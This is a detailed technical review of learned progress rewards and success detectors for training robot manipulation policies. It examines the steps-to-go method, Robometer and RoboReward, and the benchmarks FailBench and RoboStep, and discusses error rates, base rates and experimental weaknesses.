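Ghasemipour and colleagues describe their threshold rule as "very robust even in low data regimes" and significantly more reliable than adding a success classifier to the first stage of training. Both claims are hard to check because the paper gives no false-positive or false-negative rate for the threshold or the classifier. It also doesn't describe the classifier's cut-off or how the team balanced its labels. "Low data" is also relative, since the smallest simulated LanguageTable dataset had about 18,000 demonstrations and the smallest Aloha dataset had 5,000 episodes.

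The team used the learned detector only where they had no ground truth, and the paper gives the real-world experiments as its example. In these, the robot pushed blocks on physical LanguageTable stations or, in BananaTable, a banana. BananaTable is the harder test because the robot data contained no bananas. In the simulated experiments, the simulator could determine success, and the paper's wording implies that it did, though the paper doesn't confirm this for each experiment. The simulated results therefore provide little evidence about the detector.

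The paper also doesn't say whether a person or the detector judged the attempts behind its real-world success rates. Operators gave the models no labels or success signals during training. A detector can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose true success stays at 60% while the share of failures the detector counts as successes grows from 5% to 50%. If the detector catches every true success, the measured success rate rises from 62% to 80%.

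The statement about robustness is still some evidence, because one person supervised up to four robots for about 20 hours per experiment and would probably have noticed if episodes kept ending halfway through a push. But someone watching casually couldn't tell a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 10%, and this difference could matter a lot once a policy trains against the detector.

### When no camera shows the result

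An attempt at the simulated Aloha insertion task succeeds only when the peg reaches the end of the socket, and none of the four cameras shows this. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore added a small positive constant, whose size they don't give, to the reward whenever the success condition was met.

A success detector can't rely on d alone. Suppose the frames with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps left all look the same. The network then predicts their average, 2, for every one of them, as it does for a pause in a demonstration. The robot earns its reward for getting the peg to this stage and nothing for pushing it the rest of the way. A threshold of 1 never fires and a threshold of 2 fires up to four steps early, so no value of s separates a peg that is nearly in from one that is fully in.

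The Aloha results therefore don't show that a learned reward is enough for this task. A physical robot would need a substitute for the bonus, such as a contact sensor or a person who checks each insertion. The team built a physical copy of the task but ran out of time before completing a practice run on it.

Low image resolution may have made things worse, since each camera view reached the network at roughly 100 × 100 pixels, compared with 480 × 640 in typical Aloha work. Sharper images could help the model detect a small gap that is visible to a camera, but not one hidden by the socket. The model's output also can't indicate that the necessary view is missing, a limitation shared by all 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested on RRM-Bench-1K.

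### Detectors on unfamiliar robots and tasks

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well success detection transfers between datasets. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real-world. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or constructed afterwards. Thirteen vision-language models received the instruction and images of a finished attempt and judged whether it had succeeded.

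The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. RoboReward-8B averaged 0.62 and missed all 30 failures in a set of scripted kitchen tasks.

Specialised training didn't help on unfamiliar data. All five models trained specifically to judge robot attempts scored below the general models they started from, though two of the gaps were tiny. RoboReward-8B's starting model scored 0.675. Guardian, another specialist, scored 0.74 and 0.85 on two datasets from its own developers, but averaged only 0.60 on the other eleven datasets that contained both successes and failures.

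A detector can therefore perform much better in the setting it was trained in than the FailBench averages suggest. This is partly encouraging for the steps-to-go recipe, but a detector that worked on one robot may not work on another.

The models did well when an object's visible movement showed whether the task had succeeded, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was properly seated. On a set of precise assembly tasks, which closely resemble the Aloha insertion, average accuracy was 0.52 and the best model reached only 0.60. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues likewise warn that Robometer can't directly sense contact forces or the stability of a grasp.

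Cropping the images to the part that showed whether the task had succeeded raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain on the assembly tasks was similarly small, from 0.567 to 0.591. Low resolution therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning produced by Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in the test. In ambiguous cases, it tended to end in a verdict of success. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, the verdict was success even though the reasoning left open whether the toy was inside. In another attempt, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but according to the reasoning it was clearly visible in the bowl. The team followed no fixed protocol and examined only a small share of one model's errors, so this bias is plausible but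 has not been measured.

FailBench didn't include Robometer or a steps-to-go threshold. It also didn't include GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model at ranking finished runs on RRM-Bench-1K, so newer general models may well do better. On the other hand, the models it tested were given the whole attempt and answered once. A detector that ends episodes has to check for success repeatedly while the robot is still moving, and any of those checks can be wrong.

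### Wrong objects and base rates

Wrong-object failures are hard for a detector because the scene can look finished. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used RoboReward as both the reward and the success detector for a robot arm, it often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. These researchers developed a competing model, but Luo and colleagues independently found something similar on their drawer task. There, RoboReward-8B's expected grade averaged 4.8 out of 5 both for successes and for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The average over all attempts was 4.2, although only 17% succeeded.

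Robometer has the same weakness on this task. Its published training recipe ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to 4,464 simulated attempts to open the middle drawer. It accepted 89.4% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer, compared with 73.4% of successes and 1.6% of other failures, in which the robot had achieved nothing.

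How much damage this does depends on how common each outcome is. One of the starting policies in the same study succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table applies the firing rates above to 1,000 attempts with these outcome rates.

| Outcome | Attempts | Test fires on | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 172 | 73.4% | 126 |
| Wrong-object failure | 141 | 89.4% | 126 |
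| Other failure | 687 | 1.6% | 11 |

Half of the successes the detector declares on the first two outcomes are false. With the other failures included, 137 of the 263 declared successes (52%) are false. Yet the detector's balanced accuracy in this example is 0.78, about the same as the best model's average on FailBench. Its plain accuracy is 82%, slightly below the 83% that a detector would get by never declaring success.

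The example is only an illustration, because its firing rates and starting rates come from different policies. The 4,464 attempts were collected while policies trained against Robometer's score. That training favours attempts that Robometer rates highly, so the 89% may be higher than it would be for an untrained policy. But even in the original attempts alone, about 41% of the firings were false.

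Base rates also explain some high published accuracies. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialists in FailBench, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts failed. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on a balanced sample from the same dataset. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, so it would almost never end an episode if used as a success detector.

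False firings make up a smaller share of all firings as a policy improves. If the drawer policy succeeded in 60% of attempts and still opened the wrong drawer in 14%, about 77% of the firings would be correct. The detector is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the policy is still learning which behaviour to repeat.

Raising the threshold wouldn't fix the drawer detector. When a random success from the 4,464 attempts was compared with a random wrong-object failure, the success had the higher final probability only about 20% of the time. A higher threshold would therefore tend to reject successes faster than wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and under Robometer's recipe the detector still accepted wrong-object failures more often than successes.

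A steps-to-go threshold isn't necessarily this bad. The LanguageTable demonstrations cover tens of thousands of different instructions for the same few blocks, so the network has to learn which block an instruction refers to in order to predict the remaining steps. If the robot only ever opened the middle drawer in the demonstrations, the network could predict the remaining steps without learning which drawer the instruction refers to. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't report how often their detector fired on the wrong block, which would be the most useful number.

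### What each kind of error does to training

A false positive ends the episode before later observations can reveal the mistake. Suppose d falls from 6 to 4 and then to 1 because the gripper covers a badly placed peg. With γ = 0.9, the first action has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If the gripper moved away on the next step, d might jump to 12, and the return would drop to 4.7 − 0.81 × 11 = −4.2. A detector with a threshold of 1 stops the episode before that step, so training makes the actions that led to the bad placement more likely instead of less likely.

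Stopping early can also increase the robot's total reward, because Robometer's recipe penalizes every step until the detector fires. In the drawer attempts, the test fired at step 236 on average when the robot opened the wrong drawer, compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer also avoided about 59 steps of penalties. In tasks with several stages, a false positive can start the next stage before the robot has finished the current one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues partly blame such unreliable transitions for RoboReward's poor results on a two-stage task.

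A false negative usually does less harm than a false positive under the steps-to-go reward. If d settles at 3 after a true success and the threshold is 1, the robot still earns nearly all of the available reward. The main harm is wasted data. Each round of practice uses 1,024 recorded steps, and if the robot succeeds in 40 steps and then idles for 60, most of the recorded steps are useless. The robot may also keep moving and undo its work, because the demonstrations end at success and don't teach the policy to stay still afterwards.

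False negatives do more harm when the detector misses some ways of succeeding more often than others, because the policy then shifts towards the more reliably detected methods, even if they are slower. They also do more harm when the reward includes a separate bonus for success, because the robot then misses the whole bonus rather than just the reward for the last few steps of progress.

The steps-to-go recipe has a further problem, since one frozen network supplies both the reward and the detector. Without discounting, the total reward is the first d minus the last. The detector fires only when the last d is at most s, so every episode that it ends has earned at least

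$$d(o_0, g) - s.$$

When a detector built from progress predictions registers a success, the reward is nearly at its maximum, whether or not the robot succeeded. Both depend on the same prediction, so the reward can't be used to catch the detector's mistakes. Robometer's separate success output doesn't fully avoid this problem, because it uses the same internal features as the progress output.

Combining success detectors helps much less than it would if their errors were unrelated, in which case two detectors that each accepted 5% of failures would both accept only 0.25%. In FailBench, two detectors had an average of only 28% of their combined errors in common. Yet when Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best models, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, and on the assembly tasks the vote reached just 0.55. If the images don't show whether a part is seated,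 adding more models is unlikely to help much. A force reading or a check of the object's position would add information that the cameras lack.

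## Training robots on the steps-to-go reward

Ghasemipour and colleagues had policies practise with the steps-to-go reward, in simulation and on real robots, and compared each one with the cloned policy it started from. The cloned policies follow the design of *RT-2* (2023), in which a vision-language model outputs robot actions as text tokens. The table lists the experiments for which they report numerical success rates. Practice raised the success rate in all of them, by 22 to 37 percentage points.

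| Where the robot practised | Data before practice | Success before | Success after | Cloning with more data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated LanguageTable | 10% of the simulated demonstrations | 45% | 75% | 60% (8 times the data) |
| Real LanguageTable | 20% of the real demonstrations | about 63% | 87–88% | about 62% (4 times the data) |
| Real LanguageTable | 80% of the real demonstrations | about 62% | 87–88% | – |
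| Simulated LanguageTable | 80% of the real demonstrations | 22% | 59% | – |
| Real table with a banana | 80% of the real demonstrations, plus practice with blocks | 63% | 85% | – |

### Starting from bad demonstrations

The simplest experiment is the toy navigation task with detours in its demonstrations. A point, rather than a robot, starts at a random position and has to reach a random target. Two small networks learned to copy a hand-written controller's movements and to predict steps-to-go.

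The cloned policy copied the detours. After practice, the policy headed almost straight for the target, although it never received the true reward. Practice on d can therefore remove a fault present in all the demonstrations, which cloning can't do. However, the published evidence consists of sample paths rather than a success rate. The task also involves only a moving point, which can't drop anything or hide anything from a camera, so it leaves out most of the situations in which d is likely to be wrong.

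### Pushing blocks in simulation

The simulated LanguageTable dataset, from *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), contains 181,020 demonstrations of many kinds of instruction. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model on each of three subsets, containing 10%, 20% and 80% of the data. The policies then practised only Block2Block tasks, in which the robot pushes one named block to another. There are 56 possible pairs, and an attempt succeeds when the two blocks are close enough. The team ran practice with three random seeds per subset and stopped when success appeared to plateau.

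On every subset, practice multiplied the success rate by at least 1.5 and used less than 2% extra episodes. The results varied little between seeds. On the largest subset, where cloning succeeded about 60% of the time, a 1.5-fold gain means a success rate of roughly 90%.

The team estimates that 47% of the instructions are Block2Block, so the full dataset has about 85,000 Block2Block demonstrations. After training on the smallest subset, 10% of the data, the robots practiced for about 1% of that number, or 850 episodes. This practice helped twice as much as moving from the 10% subset to the 80% subset, which adds about 60,000 Block2Block demonstrations.

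One likely reason is that practice exposes the policy to its own mistakes, while further demonstrations mostly repeat situations it already handles. But practice also focused on one family of tasks, while the cloned policies had to learn every family. Ghasemipour and colleagues count only Block2Block episodes, which makes the amounts of data comparable but doesn't remove this difference in focus. Training the cloned policy further on Block2Block demonstrations alone would have been a stricter baseline.

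### Pushing blocks with real robots

The team ran the hardware experiment three times. One run started from 80% of the real demonstrations and used three robots. The other two started from 20%, one with three robots and one with four. Each run took about 20 hours, in four-hour sessions over five days. One person watched all the robots and reset a station if a block fell off the table or if nobody had shuffled the blocks for about five minutes.

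Success rose from 62–63% to 87–88% with about 3% more Block2Block episodes. Three successful runs are good evidence that the method works repeatedly on this task, since reinforcement learning on real robots is often unstable. However, only one of the three used the larger dataset.

The two cloned policies performed equally well although one had four times as much data. The cloned baseline seems to be weak, though, so this may not mean that only practice can bring further improvement. Ghasemipour and colleagues' cloned policy succeeded in about 60% of simulated tasks with 80% of the simulated data. Lynch and colleagues trained a much simpler cloned policy on the same kind of data and reached about 77%, and the version of *RT-2* built on the same 3-billion-parameter model as Ghasemipour and colleagues' policy reached 90%. Lynch and colleagues also found that their policy kept improving with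 each doubling of the data, though by less each time.

Those higher figures cover all five task families in the simulator, not just Block2Block. The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Block2Block is about as hard as average. In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024), one policy succeeded in 58% of Block2Block attempts and 62% of attempts overall, and another succeeded in 76% of Block2Block attempts and 77% overall. Differences in training or testing could also contribute.

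A weak baseline makes it less convincing that practice helps more than collecting eight times as many demonstrations, because a better cloning setup might have made more use of the extra data. It doesn't undermine the improvement from practice, since the policies before and after practice faced the same task.

### Episodes and robot time

In their paper's introduction, Ghasemipour and colleagues write that "10% additional robot time" raised success from 45% to 75%. Their project page describes the additional data as 10% more episodes, while the paper's results section gives 1%. All three figures refer to the same 850 or so episodes, which are 1% of the Block2Block demonstrations in the full dataset, 10% of those in the subset, and about 5% of the subset across all tasks.

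The 10% figure is therefore correct for Block2Block episodes, but it doesn't measure robot time. To create the simulated dataset, annotators marked an average of 22 overlapping stretches in each 37-second recording, so each demonstration required only about 1.7 seconds of robot operation. A practice episode produces only one trajectory. If practice episodes lasted five seconds, 850 of them would take 1.2 hours, or 14% of the recording time used for a tenth of the dataset. At ten seconds each, they would take 28%. Either total is far less than the 60 hours of recording used for the extra demonstrations.

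The hardware runs are harder to compare. Three or four robots ran roughly 6,000 episodes over 20 hours, or 60–80 robot-hours in total. Each episode took more than half a minute on average, including resets and pauses while the policy updated. A fifth of the real dataset corresponds to about 770 hours of remote-controlled operation, but annotators had labelled only about 130 of them. Practice therefore added robot time equal to 8–10% of the full 770 hours, or about half of the labelled hours.

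Practice has a clearer advantage in human effort. Remote control needs one operator per robot, plus annotators to watch the recordings and write the instructions. A practice run needed one person for 20 hours.

### Inserting a peg

The simulated Aloha task is much harder to control than LanguageTable. Each decision requires 70 numbers (five successive positions for each of 14 joints), compared with two for LanguageTable. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies on 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, then ran practice with three seeds for each. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes did better than one cloned from 10,000 demonstrations and about as well as one cloned from 15,000.

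This saving is smaller than in LanguageTable, because practice added 50% to the number of episodes here, compared with 10% there. It also saved no human effort, because a small policy generated the demonstrations and generating more would have taken only computing time.

The reward also included the simulator's bonus for true insertion, so it wasn't purely learned. The paper doesn't include a run with the bonus alone, which would show how much the changes in d contributed. The experiment does show that a simple algorithm like REINFORCE can train a policy with 70 outputs.

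### Where the quality of the reward comes from

In another experiment, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the policy and the training algorithm the same and changed only the reward model. They compared three versions of PaLI, the vision-language model behind both:

- The standard version had learned from images and text together before it saw any robot data.
- Uni-PaLI combined a vision model and a language model that had each learned separately.
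- Scratch had the same architecture but started from random weights.

Each version then learned steps-to-go from the same LanguageTable demonstrations. Cloned policies built from Uni-PaLI and Scratch performed far worse than the standard policy, even after very long training. The team therefore started every practice run from a standard policy, so that differences in results would come from the reward.

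The standard reward model produced the best policies, followed by Uni-PaLI and then Scratch. With 10% or 20% of the demonstrations, practice with the Scratch reward gave hardly any meaningful improvement, and results varied widely between seeds. Practice with the standard reward model and 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than practice with Uni-PaLI and 80%, although both the policy and the reward model had four times as many demonstrations in the Uni-PaLI runs.

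A plausible explanation is that joint training on images and text teaches a model which part of an image a phrase refers to. To predict the steps left for "move the blue moon to the red pentagon", the network has to find both blocks. The other two versions have to learn this from robot demonstrations, which is harder with only 18,000 of them. The explanation fits the larger gaps on small datasets, but the paper doesn't report each model's prediction accuracy or the kinds of mistakes it made.

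The experiment shows that the reward formula isn't enough by itself. All three reward models used the same difference in d, and it worked well only when the network predicting d was good. The gains are also unlikely to come merely from extra training on one task, since the Scratch runs had that too.

### Rendered blocks and a real banana

The team also tested practice in settings missing from the demonstrations. In the first test, the policy and the reward model learned only from real-robot data, and the policy then practised in the simulator. Its success rate rose from 22% to 59% with 3% extra episodes, matching that of a policy cloned from 80% of the simulated demonstrations. The policy improved much more slowly with the Uni-PaLI reward model.

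The simulator and the real table differ in their blocks as well as their graphics. Lynch and colleagues list eight blocks for each, and only the blue cube and the green star appear in both. The simulator also has crescents and pentagons, which the real set lacks, so the reward model had to recognise objects that were absent from its robot data.

Robotics teams usually want to practise in simulation and then use the policy on a real robot. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested transfer from real to simulation instead because it was easier to run. They expect transfer from simulation to real to work as well, which is plausible but untested. Real camera images vary more than rendered ones, so a reward model trained on real images may adapt more easily to a simulator than one trained on rendered images would to the real world.

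In the second test, a prosthetic banana replaced all the blocks on the real table, and the robot was instructed to push it to one of nine places. None of the demonstrations included a banana or a table without blocks. A banana is hard to push because it turns when pushed off-centre, and *RT-2* lists a banana among the objects its policy failed to control.

After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The policy learned to push the banana at its middle or tips, which kept it from spinning. No demonstrator had done this, so the improvement can't come from copying the demonstrations better.

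The result also suggests why a reward model might generalise further than a policy. The reward model only has to detect that the banana is getting closer to the right place, and the robot can then discover through practice which pushes move it there.

Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the outcome as a new skill that goes far beyond the training data. This is true of the contact points, but the task was fairly familiar. The demonstrations include pushing blocks to named places, and the policy succeeded 63% of the time before it had practised with a banana. That policy had already practised with blocks in the 80% hardware run, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy trained only by cloning would do.

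Practice on Block2Block seemed to help with other instructions, though the team gives no numbers. The team then had the robots practice all kinds of instructions and saw clear gains, but left these results out of the main experiments because operators had set up some stations incorrectly for part of the time.

### Practice inside generated video

*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (2023), which Ghasemipour co-authored, used the same reward formula, training algorithm and γ (0.9). The policy trained inside UniSim, a neural network that generates video of what would happen after each action, rather than on a robot or in a conventional simulator.

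Over 48 LanguageTable tasks, success rose from 58% to 81%. The largest gain was on pointing at a named block, from 12% to 71%, even though the data contained few demonstrations of pointing. This suggests that a reward model can help with a task that has too little data for cloning.

However, the researchers judged success by watching the generated videos. If UniSim draws a block in the wrong place, the reward model and the person judging the attempt both evaluate the same false image. The paper lists such hallucinations as a limitation. It shows the trained policy completing pushes on a real robot, but gives no success rate. The experiment confirms that a policy can learn from this reward in another environment, but provides little evidence about how often the policy would succeed on a real robot.

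### Training past the peak

Ghasemipour and colleagues report that success can fall after peaking if the robot keeps practising. They suggest that over-optimisation of the reward is the cause, and call for better stopping rules or stronger limits on how far the policy can change. They don't say how large the decline was or how often it happened, and they leave investigating the cause to later work.

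Over-optimisation is a reasonable guess, since a frozen reward model isn't corrected when the policy exploits its errors. But the training algorithm could also be responsible. As shown earlier, even ordinary progress gives a positive return at γ = 0.9, so REINFORCE keeps making the policy's usual actions more likely. The policy may gradually stop trying alternatives and lose its ability to recover from unusual situations. The loss also has no term that directly penalises moving away from the cloned policy.

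Comparing the learned reward with true success would help separate these explanations. If the reward kept rising while success fell, the policy would be exploiting errors in d or preferences built into the formula. If both fell, unstable updates would be the more likely cause. The published training curves show success rates and, for Aloha, episode lengths, but not the learned reward.

The decline makes it important to know when to stop training. In simulation, the team could track the true success rate and stop at the plateau. When a robot practises without human labels, d is the only measure of progress, and it would be misleading if the policy had learned to exploit it. Someone would have to check the policy's attempts from time to time, which adds back some of the human work.

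The successful runs may also have been too short to expose serious faults in the reward. If practice episodes averaged 50 steps, the 850 episodes in the smallest simulated experiment would fill the training buffer about 40 times, allowing roughly 660 policy updates. Longer training would give the policy more chances to reach states where d is wrong.

### How much credit the reward deserves

A better policy doesn't by itself prove that the reward was good because, as Liang and colleagues point out, success after training also depends on the starting policy, exploration and the optimisation method. The comparison of reward models partly answers this objection, because it changed only the reward and the results differed. But all three models used the same formula, the difference in d, so the study can't show whether that formula works better than another.

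Two further baselines would have helped. The simulator knows when an attempt succeeds, so the team could have run the same algorithm with true success as the only reward. If that had worked equally well, the main benefit of d would be replacing a human judge rather than guiding the robot step by step. The team could also have used behaviour cloning on the successful practice episodes, which would show how much of the gain requires a dense reward.

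The tasks on real robots also suited the method. The labelled real LanguageTable demonstrations last 5.8 seconds on average, or about 29 steps at five decisions per second. Pushing one block to another has few stages that look alike, and a bad push usually leaves the block on the table for another try. If the block leaves the table, a person puts it back. A robot working alone would have to recover from these failures or learn to avoid them.

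The physical Aloha task would have been a more demanding test. The cloned policies had reasonable success rates, but the original system sent images to remote computers for every decision and couldn't reliably sustain ten decisions per second. The team built a second version that ran the policy next to the robot but never completed a practice run with it. The published hardware results therefore cover only pushing objects across a table.

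## Training experiments that compare learned progress rewards

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared reward models that all used the same formula. Several other teams have since trained policies on competing rewards, usually by briefly fine-tuning a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the reward, such as the success detector or the training algorithm.

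### Robometer against RoboReward

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues started from π0, a pretrained policy that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. They improved it with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small second network to choose the noise. The robot can therefore make only movements that π0 can produce from some noise.

The robot had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. The rack blocked the gripper if it came in too low, and π0 succeeded only 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps of practice, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) and the one trained with RoboReward in 11 of 20 (55%). The paper's appendix reports this as a 55% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 30 percentage points. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would arise by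 chance about one time in twelve.

RoboReward and Robometer differed much more clearly in how accurately they identified successes during practice. RoboReward classified 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of these were failures, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer classified 18 attempts as successes, all correctly.

In a second task, the robot had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. π0 tended to drop the corn next to the pot. RoboReward often counted this as a success, so the robot moved on to the lid, and the resulting policy dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. The success rate stayed at 20% after practice with RoboReward but rose to 70% after practice with Robometer.

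Each model supplied both the reward and the success detector, so these results don't show how much of the gap came from each. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to RoboReward. Its developers trained it to grade finished attempts, but here it also had to grade unfinished ones. The team also used the version with 4 billion parameters rather than the more accurate one with 8 billion.

Robometer may not do as well on other tasks. When Luo and colleagues computed rewards the same way for their drawer attempts, a randomly chosen success earned more than a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 12.5% of the time.

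At each step before success in these experiments, Robometer's reward is the robot's predicted progress minus 1. The robot is therefore penalized for the progress that remains, much as in the method of Hartikainen and colleagues. The 85% result is evidence that Robometer's predictions were useful on this task, but it doesn't test the formula d(now) − d(next), because this reward isn't a progress difference either.

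### A person as the reward model

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) included a policy trained on human judgements for comparison, which most of these studies lack. It also used DSRL, but with a different robot arm and pretrained policy. The reward came only at the end of each attempt. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, each gave a grade from 1 to 5. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts, and then had 20 trials per task.

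| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is too large to attribute to chance. Its 25-point deficit against the human is less certain, because two equally good policies would show a gap that large about one time in five.

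The steps-to-go experiments never tested true success as the only reward, but in the human row, a single number at the end of each attempt was enough to raise success from 5% to 75% and from 10% to 90%. Some short tasks therefore don't need a dense reward, provided the starting policy succeeds occasionally and the algorithm makes good use of each attempt. On tasks like these, the main benefit of a learned reward is that nobody has to watch and score the robot.

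Lee and colleagues trained three reward models on three simulated manipulation tasks. One predicted success or failure, one predicted progress from 0 to 1, and one predicted progress in five grades. Policies trained on either progress model learned nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on the success model did much worse. The true signal was also binary, so the difficulty was in learning to predict success, not in using it as a reward. This agrees with Ghasemipour and colleagues, who preferred thresholding a count to training a classifier, although Lee and colleagues' models graded whole attempts.

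They also ran reinforcement learning separately with checkpoints from different points in the five-grade model's training. A checkpoint's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policy (r = 0.83). This supports using offline tests to choose between versions of one model on a known task. It is weaker evidence for using them to choose between models from different developers, whose errors may differ in kind as well as in size.

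Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran a similar experiment on what goes into the training data. They trained versions of Robometer with and without comparisons between pairs of videos, and with and without failed attempts. They then used a standard algorithm to train policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five random seeds for each reward. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on both comparisons and failures, and needed two to four times less practice than with a reward for success alone. The version trained only on progress labels already had a VOC of 0.96, so this standard test would have given little indication of how much the reward could still improve.

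### Robo-Dopamine and the γ correction

Tan and colleagues report the largest average gain across several tasks in any of these studies. On eight real tasks, including insertion, folding and assembly, policies cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded 9.8% of the time. Their average success rate rose to 95.2% after practice with the Robo-Dopamine reward and to 68.0% after practice with a reward for success alone.

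According to the paper's abstract, the policies reached a 95% success rate after about 150 rollouts, or an hour of robot time. But the rollout count in the results table is the number needed to reach 80% of the final success rate. By that definition, the policies had a success rate of about 76% after 150 rollouts and needed more to reach 95%.

The policies also used different training algorithms, Cal-QL with Robo-Dopamine and ConRFT with the success reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain the 27-point gap. In simulation, where the baseline used the standard PPO algorithm, the two rewards led to almost equal final success rates of 81.0% and 79.9%. Robo-Dopamine's clearest benefit in simulation was faster learning, since it reached 80% of its final success rate in 395 rollouts instead of 560.

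The team also removed parts of the system one at a time and retrained on three real tasks.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| One progress estimate instead of the average of three | 62.5–70.0% |
| Reward model not adapted to the task | 63.2% |
| Without the γ-corrected shaping | 41.3% |

The last row is the only direct experimental evidence in these studies for the semantic trap, the argument that a plain progress difference encourages a robot to stop short of the goal. Tan and colleagues describe this behaviour in their robot, which reached a state that was good enough and stayed there.

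The size of the effect is surprising because the two formulas differ very little per step. At γ = 0.99 and progress of 0.9, the correction penalizes waiting by only 0.009 per step, but over a long wait the penalties add up to the full 0.9 that the robot received for its progress. Precise insertion also ends in a risky movement, where the robot benefits most from stopping short. If the ablated version also lacked the separate reward for success, some of the drop in performance would come from that.

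The third row matters for anyone downloading a general reward model. Tan and colleagues normally fine-tune theirs on one demonstration of each new task. Without this step, the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones. Its successor, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), adds the rollout history to the input and trains the model on altered scenes outside the normal data.

### Two simulated comparisons with useful controls

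In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran PPO with several learned rewards, each from the same starting policy and for 768,000 simulated steps. They also ran PPO with the simulator's own reward, which shows how much a policy can improve in this set-up.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, no practice | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
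| The team's own progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's reward | 60.7% |

Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so this experiment could not have shown a large difference between good rewards. The team's model achieved about two thirds of that gain. Training with TOPReward, which uses the probability that a language model answers that the task is complete, made the policy worse.

Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward and evaluated it with five random seeds, so the reported spread of roughly one to three points reflects only chance variation in the evaluation. A second training run might have changed the order of rewards that lie only a point or two apart. The team also rewarded the level of predicted progress at every step, which risks encouraging the policy to linger. A better formula might have produced better results from the same predictions.

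Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, ran a much harder test, training policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with three seeds per task. Five learned progress rewards produced average success rates between 4% and 12%, compared with 8.8% for a reward for success alone and 67% for the hand-written rewards supplied with the simulators. Without a competent starting policy, the learned rewards were hardly more useful than rewarding success alone.

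A likely reason is that an untrained robot moves aimlessly. Progress models learn mostly from videos of reasonable attempts, so they have little basis for ranking one aimless movement above another. The steps-to-go method avoids much of this problem by first training the robot to imitate demonstrations.

RoboStep's own reward reached 49%. It splits a task into steps such as grasping and lifting, gives each a separate dense reward, and uses a vision-language model only to check whether the current step is complete. But the dense rewards use positions from the simulator, which the competing models could not access. The gap between 49% and 12% is therefore not evidence that checking steps is a better use of camera images than predicting progress.

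A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the step structure. On a subset of the tasks, the team used the same dense rewards but kept them all active at once, without bonuses for completing steps. Average success was 43%, compared with 68% when only the current step's reward was active. In both cases, the policy received the current step's number as input. Without that input, the advantage shrank from 25 points to 7, so the step structure helped mostly when the policy received the step number.

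Zhang, Yi and colleagues also injected errors into the step checks. When the checker wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps, success fell from 94% to 22%. When it wrongly rejected 30% of finished ones, success fell only to 66%, because the robot could try again. Checking too often also lowered success. On one group of tasks, the success rate was 13% with a check every 16 steps and 31% with a check every 128. Both results support using a strict threshold for a success detector, even if it misses some real successes.

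### The same reward model in different experiments

Robometer and RoboReward both appear in three of these studies, so it's possible to check whether one consistently trains better policies than the other.

| Experiment | Start and algorithm | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, bowl | π0, DSRL | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, corn and lid | π0, DSRL | 20% | 20% | 70% |
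| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuned π0.5, PPO | 56% | 53% | 57% |
| Zhang, Yi and colleagues | Untrained policy, PPO | – | 8% | 4% |

Robometer leads in the first three rows and RoboReward leads in the last, although neither is very useful there. RoboReward improved a policy by 35 points in one experiment and made another policy slightly worse.

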